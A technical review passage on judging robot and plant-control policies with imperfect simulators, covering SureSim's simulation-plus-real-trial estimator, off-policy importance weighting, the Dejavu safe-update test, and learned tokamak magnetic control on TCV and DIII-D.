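Learned simulators often make tasks too easy. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, from 20 matched starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, but on three of the four tasks the simulated scores were slightly too high. *GroundedDream* (2026), which used a physics simulator in place of a real robot for its comparison, describes a likely reason. A simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations has few examples of mistakes to learn from, so it tends to show a clumsy policy succeeding. This inflates the scores of weak policies most and narrows the gap between weak and strong ones. The walking-robot simulators whose training data contained no falls had the same problem.

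A learned simulator may get success rates roughly right but misrepresent how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators, mostly against a physics simulator that stood in for reality. The one that best tracked differences in success between five policies had a correlation of 0.597, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which each policy failed was only 0.052. Chance variation between runs cannot explain this, because repeating the runs in the physics simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs. In one learned simulator, that figure was 6%, and most failures happened later, when the robot put the block down. Engineers who relied on that simulator would have tried to improve how the robot placed the block instead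 of how it grasped it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy's success rate collapse. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees took a policy from 100% success to 0%. Of the seven learned simulators, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all simulators and 60 pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. This is partly because the team chose pairs where the reference success rate changed sharply, so a simulator with an equally sharp drop a few degrees away would also show too small a change at the chosen spot. The error still matters to anyone who wants to know how far a bottle can turn before the policy fails.

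### SureSim: correcting simulated results with real ones

Often engineers need to know about one policy only: how well will it do on the real robot, on average? Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, answer this with a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. To estimate what share of galaxies are spirals, for example, astronomers can let a program label all the images and have people label a small random sample to correct the program's bias. In SureSim, simulated runs are the predictions and real runs are the measurements:

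1. Decide which situations the policy should handle, such as a range of objects and positions, and give each run a score between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a large number of these situations at random, reproduce them in the simulator and run the policy in each.
3. Pick a small number of them at random and run the policy in those on the real robot too.
4. Subtract the simulated score from the real score in each pair. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
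5. Add this average difference to the average simulated score.
6. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both averages.

In its simplest form, the estimator is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where the first sum runs over N simulated runs without a real partner and the second over n pairs. Y is a real score and f a simulated one. (The main version of SureSim averages f over all N + n simulated runs, which makes little difference when N is large.) If the simulator is too generous by 10 points, both averages of f are too high by 10 points, and the error cancels.

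Take an invented policy that either succeeds or fails, with 100 paired trials:

| | Succeeds in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the robot | 68 | 2 |
| Fails on the robot | 12 | 18 |

In 100 paired trials, the policy succeeded 70 times on the real machine and 80 times in simulation, so the simulator overstates the success rate by about 10 percentage points. In 10,000 further simulated runs, the policy succeeded 78% of the time. The estimated success rate on the real machine is therefore 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.68.

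The difference Y − f is −1 in 12 pairs, +1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.13. The variance of the extra simulated scores is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. The standard error is therefore √(0.13/100 + 0.17/10,000), or 0.036, and the 95% interval runs from 61% to 75%. The 100 real runs alone would give an interval of 61% to 79%. Matching the narrower interval without a simulator would take about 160 real runs.

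This calculation uses the normal approximation, which can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few trials. Badithela and colleagues use a method that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores fall within a known range. Their method is closely related to the confidence sequences used in off-policy tests.

### When simulation saves real trials

The method helps only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores do. Write σ_Y and σ_f for the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ for the correlation between them within pairs. Then

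Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

With plentiful simulation, the first average in the estimator is almost exact, so the variance of the estimate is close to Var(Y − f)/n. Real trials alone give σ_Y²/n. If the two standard deviations are equal, the comparison becomes

2σ²(1 − ρ) < σ², which requires ρ > 0.5

At ρ = 0.75, the simulator halves the number of real trials needed. At 0.5 it saves nothing, and at 0 it doubles the variance, so engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

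This ρ measures how closely a single policy's simulated and real outcomes match from one situation to the next, whereas the earlier studies correlated average scores across policies. A simulator could predict every policy's success rate perfectly and still be useless for SureSim if it failed to predict which objects a policy would drop.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had about 120 real objects and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. They evaluated two policies. One was a general-purpose policy. The other had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it worked on other objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials.

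| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

A saving of 25% means that 60 real trials with simulation are as informative as 80 without it. For the tomato policy, each trial tested one object in five positions, so the saving is about 100 runs. Based on the variances alone, the savings would be larger, at 48% and 35%. Part of the difference comes from making the interval valid for small samples.

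In the last test, the policy averaged 0.98 on the real robot. The real scores hardly varied, so the simulated scores could explain little variation, and the simulator's errors only added noise. Doubling the amount of simulation would not have helped, because the noise was in the differences between the paired real and simulated scores.

Engineers can raise the correlation between simulated and real results without more real trials. Badithela and colleagues gave the policy the same random seed in both settings. They also replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs from starting positions within a 2 cm square, because a tiny shift in an object's position can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

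Engineers can also give the simulator less weight by multiplying every f by a factor. With the best possible factor, the variance becomes σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is never higher than with real trials alone, so the threshold of 0.5 applies only to the plain estimator. But engineers have to estimate that factor from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested an existing method of this type, with a second simulator standing in for the real robot, and found that its intervals could contain the true average less often than they should.

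SureSim's guarantee also assumes that the simulated and real situations come from the same source, but in these experiments the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. In the four-position test, the general policy's average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder to pick up, the method lowers its estimate by about 5 points for a reason unrelated to the real objects. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the list of situations first and drawing both sets of runs from it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same estimator for delicate manipulation tasks, specifies this kind of joint random draw.

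### Rare failures

Sixty real trials have only a 6% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. If the simulator leaves out that failure and the paired trials miss it, every pair agrees and the correction is zero. SureSim's interval can still be right, since one failure in 1,000 barely changes an average. But the average is the wrong quantity for a robot arm that might hit someone. If none of the 60 trials has an accident, the engineer can be 95% confident only that accidents happen in fewer than about 5% of runs.

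Engineers can use real trials more efficiently by running them where a search in the simulator has found small safety margins. They then have to analyse those trials separately or reweight them, because SureSim's correction assumes a random sample.

### Policies trained in the simulator being tested

Most of the high correlations come from policies that learned from recordings of real robots. Wang and colleagues trained all of theirs on real data, and DREAM's three learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot. These policies could not have adapted to the simulator's errors. The Habitat policies had learned by trial and error in Habitat, and the correlation between their success in simulation and on the real robot was 0.18 until the team changed the simulator.

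*HaWMPO* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator can teach a policy to exploit the simulator's errors. A correlation of 0.98 measured before that training does not rule this out, because it describes policies trained elsewhere. Ariq and Ahmad's policies, for example, got worse on average with further training in a simulator that had ranked them accurately.

Paired trials of the newly trained policy can still reveal the problem. If a policy scores 0.95 in the simulator and 0.40 on the robot in the same situations, SureSim subtracts 0.55, whatever the reason for the difference. Engineers need new paired trials after each round of training, because a correction measured on the previous policy may be far too small for the new one.

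Engineers can also compare two policies directly on the robot. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compares a policy trained in a learned simulator with one trained in a repaired version of that simulator. For each arrangement of objects, the two policies ran one straight after the other in random order, and the person running the robot did not know which was which. In 200 trials each, the policy from the original simulator succeeded 46.0% of the time and the one from the repaired simulator 76.5%. In a two-step task, the figures were 14% and 62%. Engineers could compare a new policy with the current one in the same way, if the new policy is safe enough to run.

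## Off-policy tests: judging a new policy from the old controller's data

In a paired trial, the candidate has to act on the real machine before anyone knows whether it is safe there. An off-policy test avoids this because engineers leave the incumbent in control and use records of its runs to estimate how the candidate would have performed on the same system. The method needs a lot of data and works only if the incumbent's choices include some randomness, but it does not depend on an accurate twin.

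### Weighting the incumbent's choices

Suppose that a controller runs a pump at high or low speed, and that each alarm counts as a safety cost of 1. The incumbent chooses at random, with an 80% chance of high speed. The candidate would choose high speed only 20% of the time. The incumbent has made 1,000 decisions:

| Speed | Incumbent's choices | Alarms | Weight | Weighted alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
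| High | 800 | 80 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 |
| Low | 200 | 60 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 240 |

The incumbent had an alarm after 14% of its decisions. The candidate would choose low speed four times as often and high speed a quarter as often, so each low-speed alarm counts as four and each high-speed alarm counts as a quarter. The weighted total is 260, so the candidate would have an alarm after 26% of its decisions. This method is called importance weighting, and engineers also use it when they simulate rare failures more often than they happen.

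In a run of many steps, the ratios multiply. The weight at step t is

ρₜ = [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π_new(a|s) is the probability that the candidate chooses action a in state s, and π_old(a|s) is the incumbent's probability. The candidate's expected safety cost is then

J_C(π_new) = average over the incumbent's runs of Σ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the cost at step t. This is the per-decision form, which goes back to Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. It weights each cost only by the choices made up to that point, because later choices cannot affect it.

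The formula contains no model of the pump. The probability of a run depends on the controller's choices and on the system's responses, but the response probabilities are the same under both controllers, so they cancel in the ratio.

Engineers need to know how likely the old controller was to choose each action. A program that draws its actions at random can log these probabilities. If nobody logged them, engineers can estimate them from the data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, but unrecorded influences on operators' choices can then bias the result.

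### Why long runs are a problem

Ratios of 1.1 at each of 50 steps multiply to about 117, while ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005. One run can therefore count more than 20,000 times as much as another, even though the two controllers differ only slightly at each step.

If an incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability and a candidate chooses the first 55% of the time, every ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, and the average weight is exactly 1 at every step. After 50 steps, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is manageable. After 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 145, and a typical run has a weight below 0.01. The estimate then depends on a few very large weights, which may not occur in the data at all.

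Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran into this problem in runs of only 20 steps. Their task was mountain car, in which a weak simulated car has to climb a hill, and they scaled returns to between 0 and 1. A single weighted return could have reached about 2.5 billion, though the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. A standard formula that allows for the largest possible value gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the candidate's return. Capping the largest weighted returns raised the bound to 0.154, close to the estimate of 0.191.

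Capping can only lower an estimate. That is harmless when a team wants to show that a return is at least a certain size, but it can make a safety cost look smaller than it is. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that the per-decision formula does not always give a lower variance than weighting whole runs.

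### The overlap requirement

Now suppose the incumbent always runs the pump at high speed and has 100 alarms in 1,000 decisions. The candidate would choose high speed 20% of the time, so each alarm has a weight of 0.2, and the candidate's estimated alarm rate is 2%. Its real rate is still 26%. The estimate leaves out every alarm that would occur at low speed, because the incumbent never tried it, so a dangerous candidate looks much safer than the incumbent.

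To prevent this, the incumbent must sometimes take each action that the candidate might take in the same situation. Many conventional controllers fail this requirement because they are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same state. For example, the cooling plant's rules set the pump step equal to the demand.

A deterministic candidate is also hard to test when settings are continuous, because an incumbent that picks pump speeds at random from a continuous range will almost never pick the exact speed the candidate would. When both controllers are deterministic, the ratio is undefined for almost all actions, as *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search* (2023) points out.

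*Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) describes one workaround, which is to replace the candidate with a slightly random version so that nearby speeds count too. This introduces a bias, since a nearby speed may have a different effect. In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (2024), Lee, Guntara and colleagues reduce the error by learning how to measure the distance between actions.

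If the incumbent is deterministic, engineers have to change it. They can make it vary its settings at random within safe limits and log the probabilities, but they then have to check that the varied controller is safe. A little variation also helps only a little. If the incumbent tries low speed in 5% of its decisions and the candidate always would, each low-speed decision in the log multiplies the weight by 20.

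### Dejavu: testing a candidate before it acts

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, build these weights into a procedure for replacing controllers again and again. They call it Dejavu, and published it in November. The engineers set a limit on the average safety cost of a run, then proceed as follows:

1. Let an incumbent that meets the limit control the real system.
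2. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the incumbent and penalising large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
3. Weight each of the incumbent's recorded runs to get an estimate of the candidate's cost.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the average of these estimates, and add an allowance for costs after the recorded runs end.
5. If the total is within the limit, promote the candidate. It becomes the incumbent, and the process starts again with an empty set of records.
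6. If not, record another batch of the incumbent's runs and check again. Refuse the candidate if it reaches a cap on data or has little prospect of passing. Keep the records for testing the next candidate.

Engineers may check a candidate dozens of times in this process, and each time they could be misled by a lucky batch. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't account for repeated checks, so Dejavu uses a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one for each amount of data, with a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct. The engineers can therefore stop whenever they like.

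### The bound as a betting game

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, whose version Dejavu uses, explain the idea as a game. Scale each run's weighted cost to a number Y between 0 and 1. To test whether the true average could be as high as m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that costs will be lower than m. After the nth run, the gambler has

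Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ))

where λₙ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the run. If the true average is m, the game is fair, and no betting strategy makes money on average. The gambler might still get lucky, but a theorem that Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α units to at most α. For α = 5%, that is 20 units. If the gambler does reach 20, the engineers can rule out m.

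For example, suppose m is 0.5 and the gambler always bets λ = 1. A run with a cost of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and one with a cost of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine runs with a cost of 0.1 bring the gambler to 20.7 units, which rules out an average of 0.5. The gambler plays a separate game for every possible m, and the upper bound is the highest m at which the gambler has not reached 20.

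Others have used confidence sequences for policies that make one-step decisions, as in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026). Dejavu applies them to runs of many steps.

### Sharing one error budget over unlimited updates

A 5% risk of error on each test can add up to 100% over 20 tests, which would make the guarantee on the whole series worthless. This accumulation is easy to overlook. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, an earlier method of this kind, stated that repeated updates at most double the error rate of one test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to k times the error rate of one test for k updates.

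Dejavu sets a limit in advance on the total risk of ever deploying an unsafe policy. It divides that risk among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. The shares would soon become too small to be useful, since the 50th is 1/2,550 of the total, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses that test's share for the next test. This keeps the total risk within the limit because promoting a safe candidate is not an error, and if the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later errors don't make that failure any more likely.

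If promotions continue without a refusal, the risk available to each test settles at about 65% of the total. Dejavu also reserves part of each share for the tests that follow a refusal. It fixes these amounts before the incumbent collects any data, so the data can't influence how strict the test is.

In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5% risk for all the updates together and 2.5% for the initial policy. The method therefore guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no policy that ever controls the system has an expected cost above the limit.

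### What the guarantee assumes

The cost of each step must lie between zero and a known maximum. If engineers assume a maximum of 1 and a collision has a cost of 1,000, a single collision could make the gambler's wealth negative, and Ville's theorem would no longer apply. They could record every collision as 1, but the guarantee would then limit only how often collisions happen and not how much damage they do.

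The weights must also stay below a known maximum, which was about 2.72 in the experiments. Dejavu reduces any larger weight to that value, which can make the candidate look safer than it is. Engineers can detect this because uncapped weights average 1 and capped ones average less. Capping the ratio at every step, as some learning algorithms do, would be worse. With each ratio capped at 1, the estimated cost could never exceed the incumbent's cost, so the test could not detect a more dangerous candidate.

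Engineers must train and choose the candidate without using the incumbent's data or test results. Otherwise, the selection effect occurs in real data too. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues explain that if a team tests two policies on the same data and deploys either one that passes, its risk of error can double, and that searching over thousands of policies is far worse.

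This condition is awkward for a digital twin, because if engineers have updated the twin with the test runs, a candidate trained in it is no longer independent of those runs. They also can't adjust the next candidate in response to a narrow failure by the last one. They can use data from earlier incumbents, or split the records, as Thomas and colleagues did when they used a fifth to find the candidate and the rest to test it.

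The initial policy must be safe, because otherwise the system exceeds the limit while engineers are still collecting data for the first test. They can check the initial policy on its own runs, without any weights, but someone has to agree to run it before it has been checked.

Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent, start from the same range of conditions and take place on a system that does not change. A robot that returns to its starting position comes close to meeting these assumptions. A cooling plant runs continuously and slowly gets dirty, so last summer's records may not reflect how it behaves now. Tangri and Calliess leave such systems to future work.

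### Three deliberately wrong simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks in which a second simulator stood in for the real system. In the first, a simulated runner had to go fast but received a penalty of 1 for every time step above 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard zones. In the third, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. All the training simulators made behaviour look safer than it was in the second simulator.

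| Task | Main error in the training simulator | Limit on average cost | "Real" steps used | Average weight after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Motors 10–30% stronger in reality | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| Hazard zones | As above, plus a one-step delay | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| Frozen lake | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its permitted risk on all three tasks, each repeated 20 times, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The method from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. An algorithm that learned directly on the "real" system earned the most reward but often exceeded the risk limit.

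SPiDR, a method that trains cautiously across many varied simulators and deploys without a test, was also safe. Its official count of "real" steps is zero, but that excludes the trials on the "real" system that the researchers used to tune its caution for each task.

The last column shows that capping affected the results, removing a fifth of the weight on the runner task. If that loss were the same at every step, the paper's formula would allow an underestimate of up to 20, four times the limit. The true underestimate is probably much smaller, because the loss grows during a run and later costs count for less. Still, the strict guarantee does not cover these runs, so the evidence for their safety is experimental. Twenty repetitions are also too few to check a 10% risk closely.

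The table also shows how much data the method needs. On average, a test takes at least

2 ln(1/α) × Γ / s

runs, where s is how far the candidate's average cost is below the limit and Γ is how far the largest possible weighted cost is above it. On the runner task, a weighted cost could reach about 272, so Γ is 267. The first test has an α of about 1.9%. A candidate with an average cost of 2.5, half the limit, would therefore need at least 850 runs of 1,000 steps on average. Even one that never incurred any cost would need over 400.

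A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes about 53 hours to complete 9.57 million steps, while a cooling plant that makes one decision every five minutes takes 91 years. Dejavu in its present form could suit a laboratory robot, but it is not feasible for a single building.

### A poor simulator costs data, not safety

The simulation lemma can certify a policy only if engineers know how wrong the twin is. Dejavu does not require that number because its test does not use the twin. If the twin underestimates the safety cost, training in it produces policies whose real cost is close to or above the limit. Policies just under the limit need more data to pass, and those above it should fail however much data engineers collect, apart from the small risk of a wrong pass that they accepted at the start. Engineers can reduce the data needed by training to a stricter limit in the twin than the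 one they apply on the real system.

If the twin is bad enough, no candidate ever passes and the incumbent stays in use. That is safe, but the twin is then useless for improving the controller.

Dejavu also tests only the safety cost. A candidate that earned its reward by exploiting the simulator could pass if it was harmless, and then do worse than the incumbent it replaced. To show that a candidate is better, engineers need a second test that puts a lower bound on its reward. That test uses the same weights but needs its own share of the error budget.

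### Averages and rare disasters

In Dejavu, a policy counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit. On the runner task, a policy that broke the speed limit at every step in 4% of runs and never in the others would have an average cost of about 4, so it would count as safe.

This happens in practice, so *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) also measures the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, which can be over the limit when the overall average is within it. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average but exceeded it on a measure of this kind. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), even the "oracle", the study's idealised comparison, went over the limit in a quarter of runs.

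If engineers define a run's cost as 1 when it contains an accident and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of an accident. But showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 16,000 accident-free runs under Dejavu's betting rule and weight limit, compared with about 3,000 if engineers could run the candidate directly.

The assumption about weights does give some protection. If no weight ever exceeds 2.72, then no event in a run is more than 2.72 times as likely under the candidate as under the incumbent, and this includes disasters that no one has thought of. But the factor applies to each promotion, so ten promotions could multiply a risk by about 22,000. The protection also disappears when weights are capped, as they were in all three experiments.

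### Choosing which real trials to run

When the old controller's data lack the actions that matter, engineers have to try some of those actions on the real system. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is worth doing. In its example, a retailer uses a simulator fitted to past sales to decide how much to order. If a shop sells out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. Demand can therefore grow for years without showing in the data, and refitting the simulator to those data doesn't help.

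The researchers prove that detecting such a change always has a price. Let p be the least that it costs to try an inferior action once. A test with a false-alarm rate of α that misses a real change with probability β must then lose, on average, at least

p × (1 − α − β)

when nothing has changed. With 5% false alarms and a 10% chance of missing a change, that is 0.85p. A strategy that never risks this loss cannot do better than guess.

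They propose small experiments with a budget. At each review, the operator picks some of the machines, a fixed period and a set of actions to assign at random, then uses the simulator to calculate the expected loss in advance. The other machines carry on as before. The random assignment also provides the overlap that importance weighting needs.

Parikh and colleagues compared strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3% over the original policy, so experiments were hardly worth running. When unsold stock was expensive and demand rose widely but invisibly, experiments produced a median gain of 72% across five speeds of change, and refitting the simulator to ordinary sales data produced 51%. Experiments had their largest advantage, 21 percentage points, at a moderate speed of change.

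Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores on all machines at once, gained 50% in the same conditions. When demand had not changed and mistakes caused large losses, it lost 87 to 96% of the original policy's value. Under those conditions, the experiments lost about 2% compared with refitting, which in most cases was close to the loss the simulator predicted.

The simulator helped decide whether to run an experiment and how much to spend on it, but not which experiment to choose. Picking at random from the same list did just as well when demand had changed.

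Unlike Dejavu's test, these experiments depend on the simulator for protection. The budget limits the loss the simulator predicts, and the real loss can exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors about the tested actions. For a vending machine, the extra loss is some wasted stock, but on a machine that could injure someone, engineers would need fixed limits on the actions themselves, whatever loss the simulator predicted.

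## Deployed systems: checks during operation and results in the field

Engineers can keep checking a policy after it starts controlling real equipment, and its results there are the most direct evidence of whether it works. Fusion research has produced several years of such results, including some failures.

### Fusion control in Lausanne

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold its heat but makes it unstable, so magnetic coils have to correct its position continually. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

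Their simulator calculated the plasma's shape and the currents in the coils, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. It represented those processes with a few parameters, such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance. The team applied domain randomisation to these parameters, within ranges seen in past experiments, and hid the values from the policy.

The team also knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions. If a rollout entered one of them, the program ended it with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid them. The team also used a penalty to deal with a hardware fault. The power supply could get stuck at zero if the policy commanded too little voltage when the current in a coil changed direction. After the team penalised currents near zero, the policy learned to command more voltage at those moments.

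This protects only against weaknesses that someone has noticed. For example, the policy in the case reports that strained the machine by using coils meant for another purpose broke none of the team's written rules.

Before deployment, the team removed the random variation that the policy had used to explore and checked that the network always produced its output within 50 microseconds. On the machine, the existing controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. In a basic test, the plasma's edge was typically 0.75 cm from its target; the aim was to stay within 2 cm. The method for locating the edge is accurate only to about 1 cm. Other policies produced more unusual plasmas, including two separate ones in the same vessel for a fifth of a second.

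### A better score in the simulator, a worse one on the machine

A follow-up study on TCV tested the effect of raising the simulated score further. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) compared how well three controllers held a simple plasma steady for one second. The table shows the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge.

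| Controller | In the simulator | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated, with a stricter reward for accuracy | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The new software improved both figures. The stricter reward then halved the simulated error, but the real error rose by almost a quarter. With one experiment per controller, chance could explain the rise. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter controller may have handled this less well. That controller's error started low and grew during the experiment.

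They also tried a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points (places where its boundary crosses itself) close together, which spreads the exhaust heat over more of the wall. In the simulator, the stricter reward cut the error in the X-points' position from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm. On TCV, the error fell from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm, but the 1.74 cm covers only the time before the plasma began to swing up and down. This started 0.58 seconds after the handover, and the controller lost control of the plasma.

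### DIII-D and later work

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) ran similar controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They used the last part of experiments that other scientists had finished with, so a failure would do little harm. They left the conventional fast controller for vertical position on during the first test and switched it off partway through the next, with no visible loss of control.

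Their simulator left out the external heating that many experiments use. The team instead varied the plasma's starting temperature, and the plasma cooled down in every training rollout. On the machine, with strong heating, the policy kept the plasma's centre in place but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. For a second series of tests, the team trained new policies on temperature and density measurements from real experiments, scaled up or down and held constant during each rollout. These policies handled changes in heating without a visible effect on the plasma's position. Over 11 experiments, one of them usually kept the average error at the edge below 1.2 cm. In most cases, the X-point was still off by up to about 4 cm vertically, compared with 0.4 cm horizontally.

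Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list work on learned magnetic control, in simulation or on the machine, for five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D and the Chinese machines EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. Their own controller, so far tested only in a simulator, handles EAST's start-up phase, when the plasma has to grow and change shape. Across 1,024 combinations of targets, it reached the required type of plasma in 86% of runs and still had it at the end in 58%. For the highest third of plasma currents, only 28% of runs ended with the required type. Engineers could use the success rates for different targets to refuse requests that the controller is unlikely to meet, although the simulator's errors also affect these rates.

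### Finishing the training on the real robot

The fusion policies did not learn anything further after leaving the simulator. In *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), policies for laboratory robots first learned in a digital twin to do tasks such as loading a centrifuge tube. They then practised on the real robot for up to 25 minutes per task, with a person able to take over at any moment.

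In the last ten practice runs of each of the five tasks, the robots trained in the twin succeeded without help in 49 of 50 runs. Those trained without it succeeded in 46 of 50, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Ten runs per task also leave each task's success rate quite uncertain, since a policy with a true success rate of only 74% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Training in the twin did save time, and on picking up a tube, the policy trained there first reached 80% success after 3.9 minutes, compared with 9.2 minutes for the other policy.

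### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a candidate runs beside the incumbent without controlling anything:

1. The candidate receives the same live measurements as the incumbent and chooses an action at every step.
2. The software logs that action and carries out the incumbent's.
3. Engineers check that the candidate always answers in time, copes with missing readings and stays within the limits on settings.
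4. They look at the situations where the two controllers disagree most and ask an operator which choice is better.

This would have quickly exposed the Madrid heating policies that needed sensors the house did not have. *LC-Opt* (2025) plans a shadow phase for controllers of liquid cooling in data centres, after tests on a small physical cooling rig and before supervised control of a non-critical part of the real system.

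Shadow mode can verify a candidate's choices but not their results, because its actions are never carried out, although *LC-Opt* describes it as a way to verify performance without any risk. Suppose an incumbent heats a house with 10 kW and keeps it 20 °C warmer than the air outside, while a candidate in shadow mode selects 9 kW at every step. The log shows a 10% difference in power and a comfortable house. If the candidate were in charge, the house would cool until it was only 18 °C warmer than outside, and the log contains no readings from that colder house. Estimating the candidate's results from the log requires the weighting described in the section on off-policy tests.

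### Simulating an action before carrying it out

Once the candidate is in control, a twin can test each action first:

1. The software loads the latest measurements into the twin.
2. It simulates the proposed action, followed by a simple, well-understood fallback controller.
3. It repeats the simulation with other plausible values for uncertain quantities, such as friction.
4. If every run stays within the safety limits, with some margin, the action goes to the equipment.
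5. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

Simulating the fallback after the action is important because an action that is harmless in itself can still leave the system in a state from which it cannot recover.

All of this has to finish before the next decision is due. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes leaves plenty of time, but TCV leaves far too little. According to Tracey and colleagues, its controller acts every tenth of a millisecond, while the simulator took around two seconds for a typical step during training, which is about 20,000 times too slow. Engineers could use a fast learned simulator instead, but it would introduce additional errors.

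The fallback also needs time and space to work. A robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 cm to stop. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 10 cm, so the fallback has to take over while the arm is still at least 35 cm from a person. In one of the experiments by Degrave and colleagues, a vertical drift of the plasma would nearly triple every 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps, if nothing corrected it. A fallback would have to act within a few steps.

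Engineers must also decide what triggers the switch. Subbotin and colleagues propose a strict rule for future power plants, under which any plasma outside the conditions varied in training counts as a failure and is handed to the machine's protection system. The fallback must then be able to control the plasma in whatever state the policy leaves it, and a conventional controller designed for ordinary plasmas might not be able to hold one in a snowflake configuration.

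### Why the training twin is a weak judge

Running these checks in the twin used to train the policy will find few faults, because training has already removed most of the faults that twin could reveal.

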